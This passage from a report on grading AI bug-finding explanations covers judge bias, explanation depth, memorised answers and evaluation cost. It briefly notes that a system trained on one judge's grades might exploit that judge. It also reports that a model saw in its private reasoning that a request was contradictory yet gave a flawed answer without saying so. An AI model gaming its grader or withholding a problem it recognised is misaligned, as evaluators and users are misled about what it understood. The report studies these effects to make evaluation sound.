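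A system trained on one judge's grades might learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses. Li and colleagues checked for this by having a judge from another company regrade their best model, and the score fell only from 21.1% to 20.9%. Both judges could still share a bias toward certain wording. A more direct test is to give the judge well-written explanations that the evaluator knows to be wrong, as Kim and colleagues did, and count how many it accepts.

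### How deep an explanation has to go

People can explain the same fault correctly at several levels. One CyberGym bug exists because a program does not reject negative lengths. In the reference crash, the program ran out of memory, while GLM-5.3's input made it attempt an invalid copy. Ding and Wu counted both as the same fault because the same check was missing. A rubric based on symptoms would have treated them as different faults.

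In such cases, Kim and colleagues treat two reports as describing the same bug if one minimal fix would resolve both. Their judge correctly sorted 48 crashes into ten known bugs. Comparing the sequence of function calls that led to each crash would have split them into 20 groups.

The same idea can set how detailed an explanation must be. An explanation is detailed enough if a developer who believed it would make a repair that works. For `read_packet`, "nothing checks the declared length against the buffer size" is detailed enough, and the reviewer does not have to calculate how many bytes overflow.

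This standard is harder to apply when there is nothing to repair, as with a neural circuit, or when the evaluator chooses how broad the target is, as in an auditing game. The evaluator then has to choose a level before grading and publish it with the scores.

### Remembered explanations and unspoken ones

Grading the explanation alone cannot show whether a system recited it from its training data. The best protection is a target that no one has described in public. Kim and colleagues checked when fixes for the Windows bugs became public and concluded that at most 27 of 248 findings (11%) could reflect something a model had seen. Across all their experiments, agents found 146 previously unknown bugs that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the version studied.

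Testing a system on new bugs makes memory less useful, but there are no known answers to grade against. An evaluator who cannot find new bugs can instead run the system without access to the code, as a no-access baseline, to estimate how much of its score could come from memory. The estimate will be too low if the system recalls more when it is given the code.

The opposite error can also occur, because a system may recognize a fault without mentioning it. When asked for the compact gallon bottle, Qwen3.5-Plus noted in its private reasoning that the request was contradictory, but its answer recommended an ordinary gallon bottle. Where Chen and colleagues could read the reasoning and it identified a problem, this happened 27% of the time. A low explanation score therefore sometimes reflects a failure to report the fault, not to recognize it. The user gets the wrong bottle either way, but a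 developer would need to fix a different problem.

### Paying for explanations

Stricter evaluations are harder to build and more expensive to run. Shi and colleagues prepared tasks that require an agent to find, trigger and repair a bug. Their first filter removed about half of the recorded vulnerabilities and left about 1,400. Problems with building and testing the programs reduced these to about 800. Experts then rejected about a quarter of those, which left 615 tasks in the first version. DeepBinary's 204 agent runs cost $53,500 in model use alone, or about $260 each.

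Some of the grading can be automatic. Ding and Wu first compared each successful input's crash report with the reference. If the type of crash and the last three relevant function calls matched, they assumed the fault was the same. This settled 782 of 1,435 cases without a judge model. This method could confuse two bugs that crash in the same way, so someone should check a sample of the matches.

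An evaluator who can score only location on the full test can still read a random sample of the hits to check whether each gives the right cause. Suppose a system has a location score of 60%, and 30 of 100 sampled hits give the wrong cause. The true share of wrong causes among its hits is then probably between 22% and 40%, so the system correctly explained roughly 36% to 47% of the faults. That range is too wide to separate two similar systems, but it does show that the 60% score greatly overstates how many faults the system understood.
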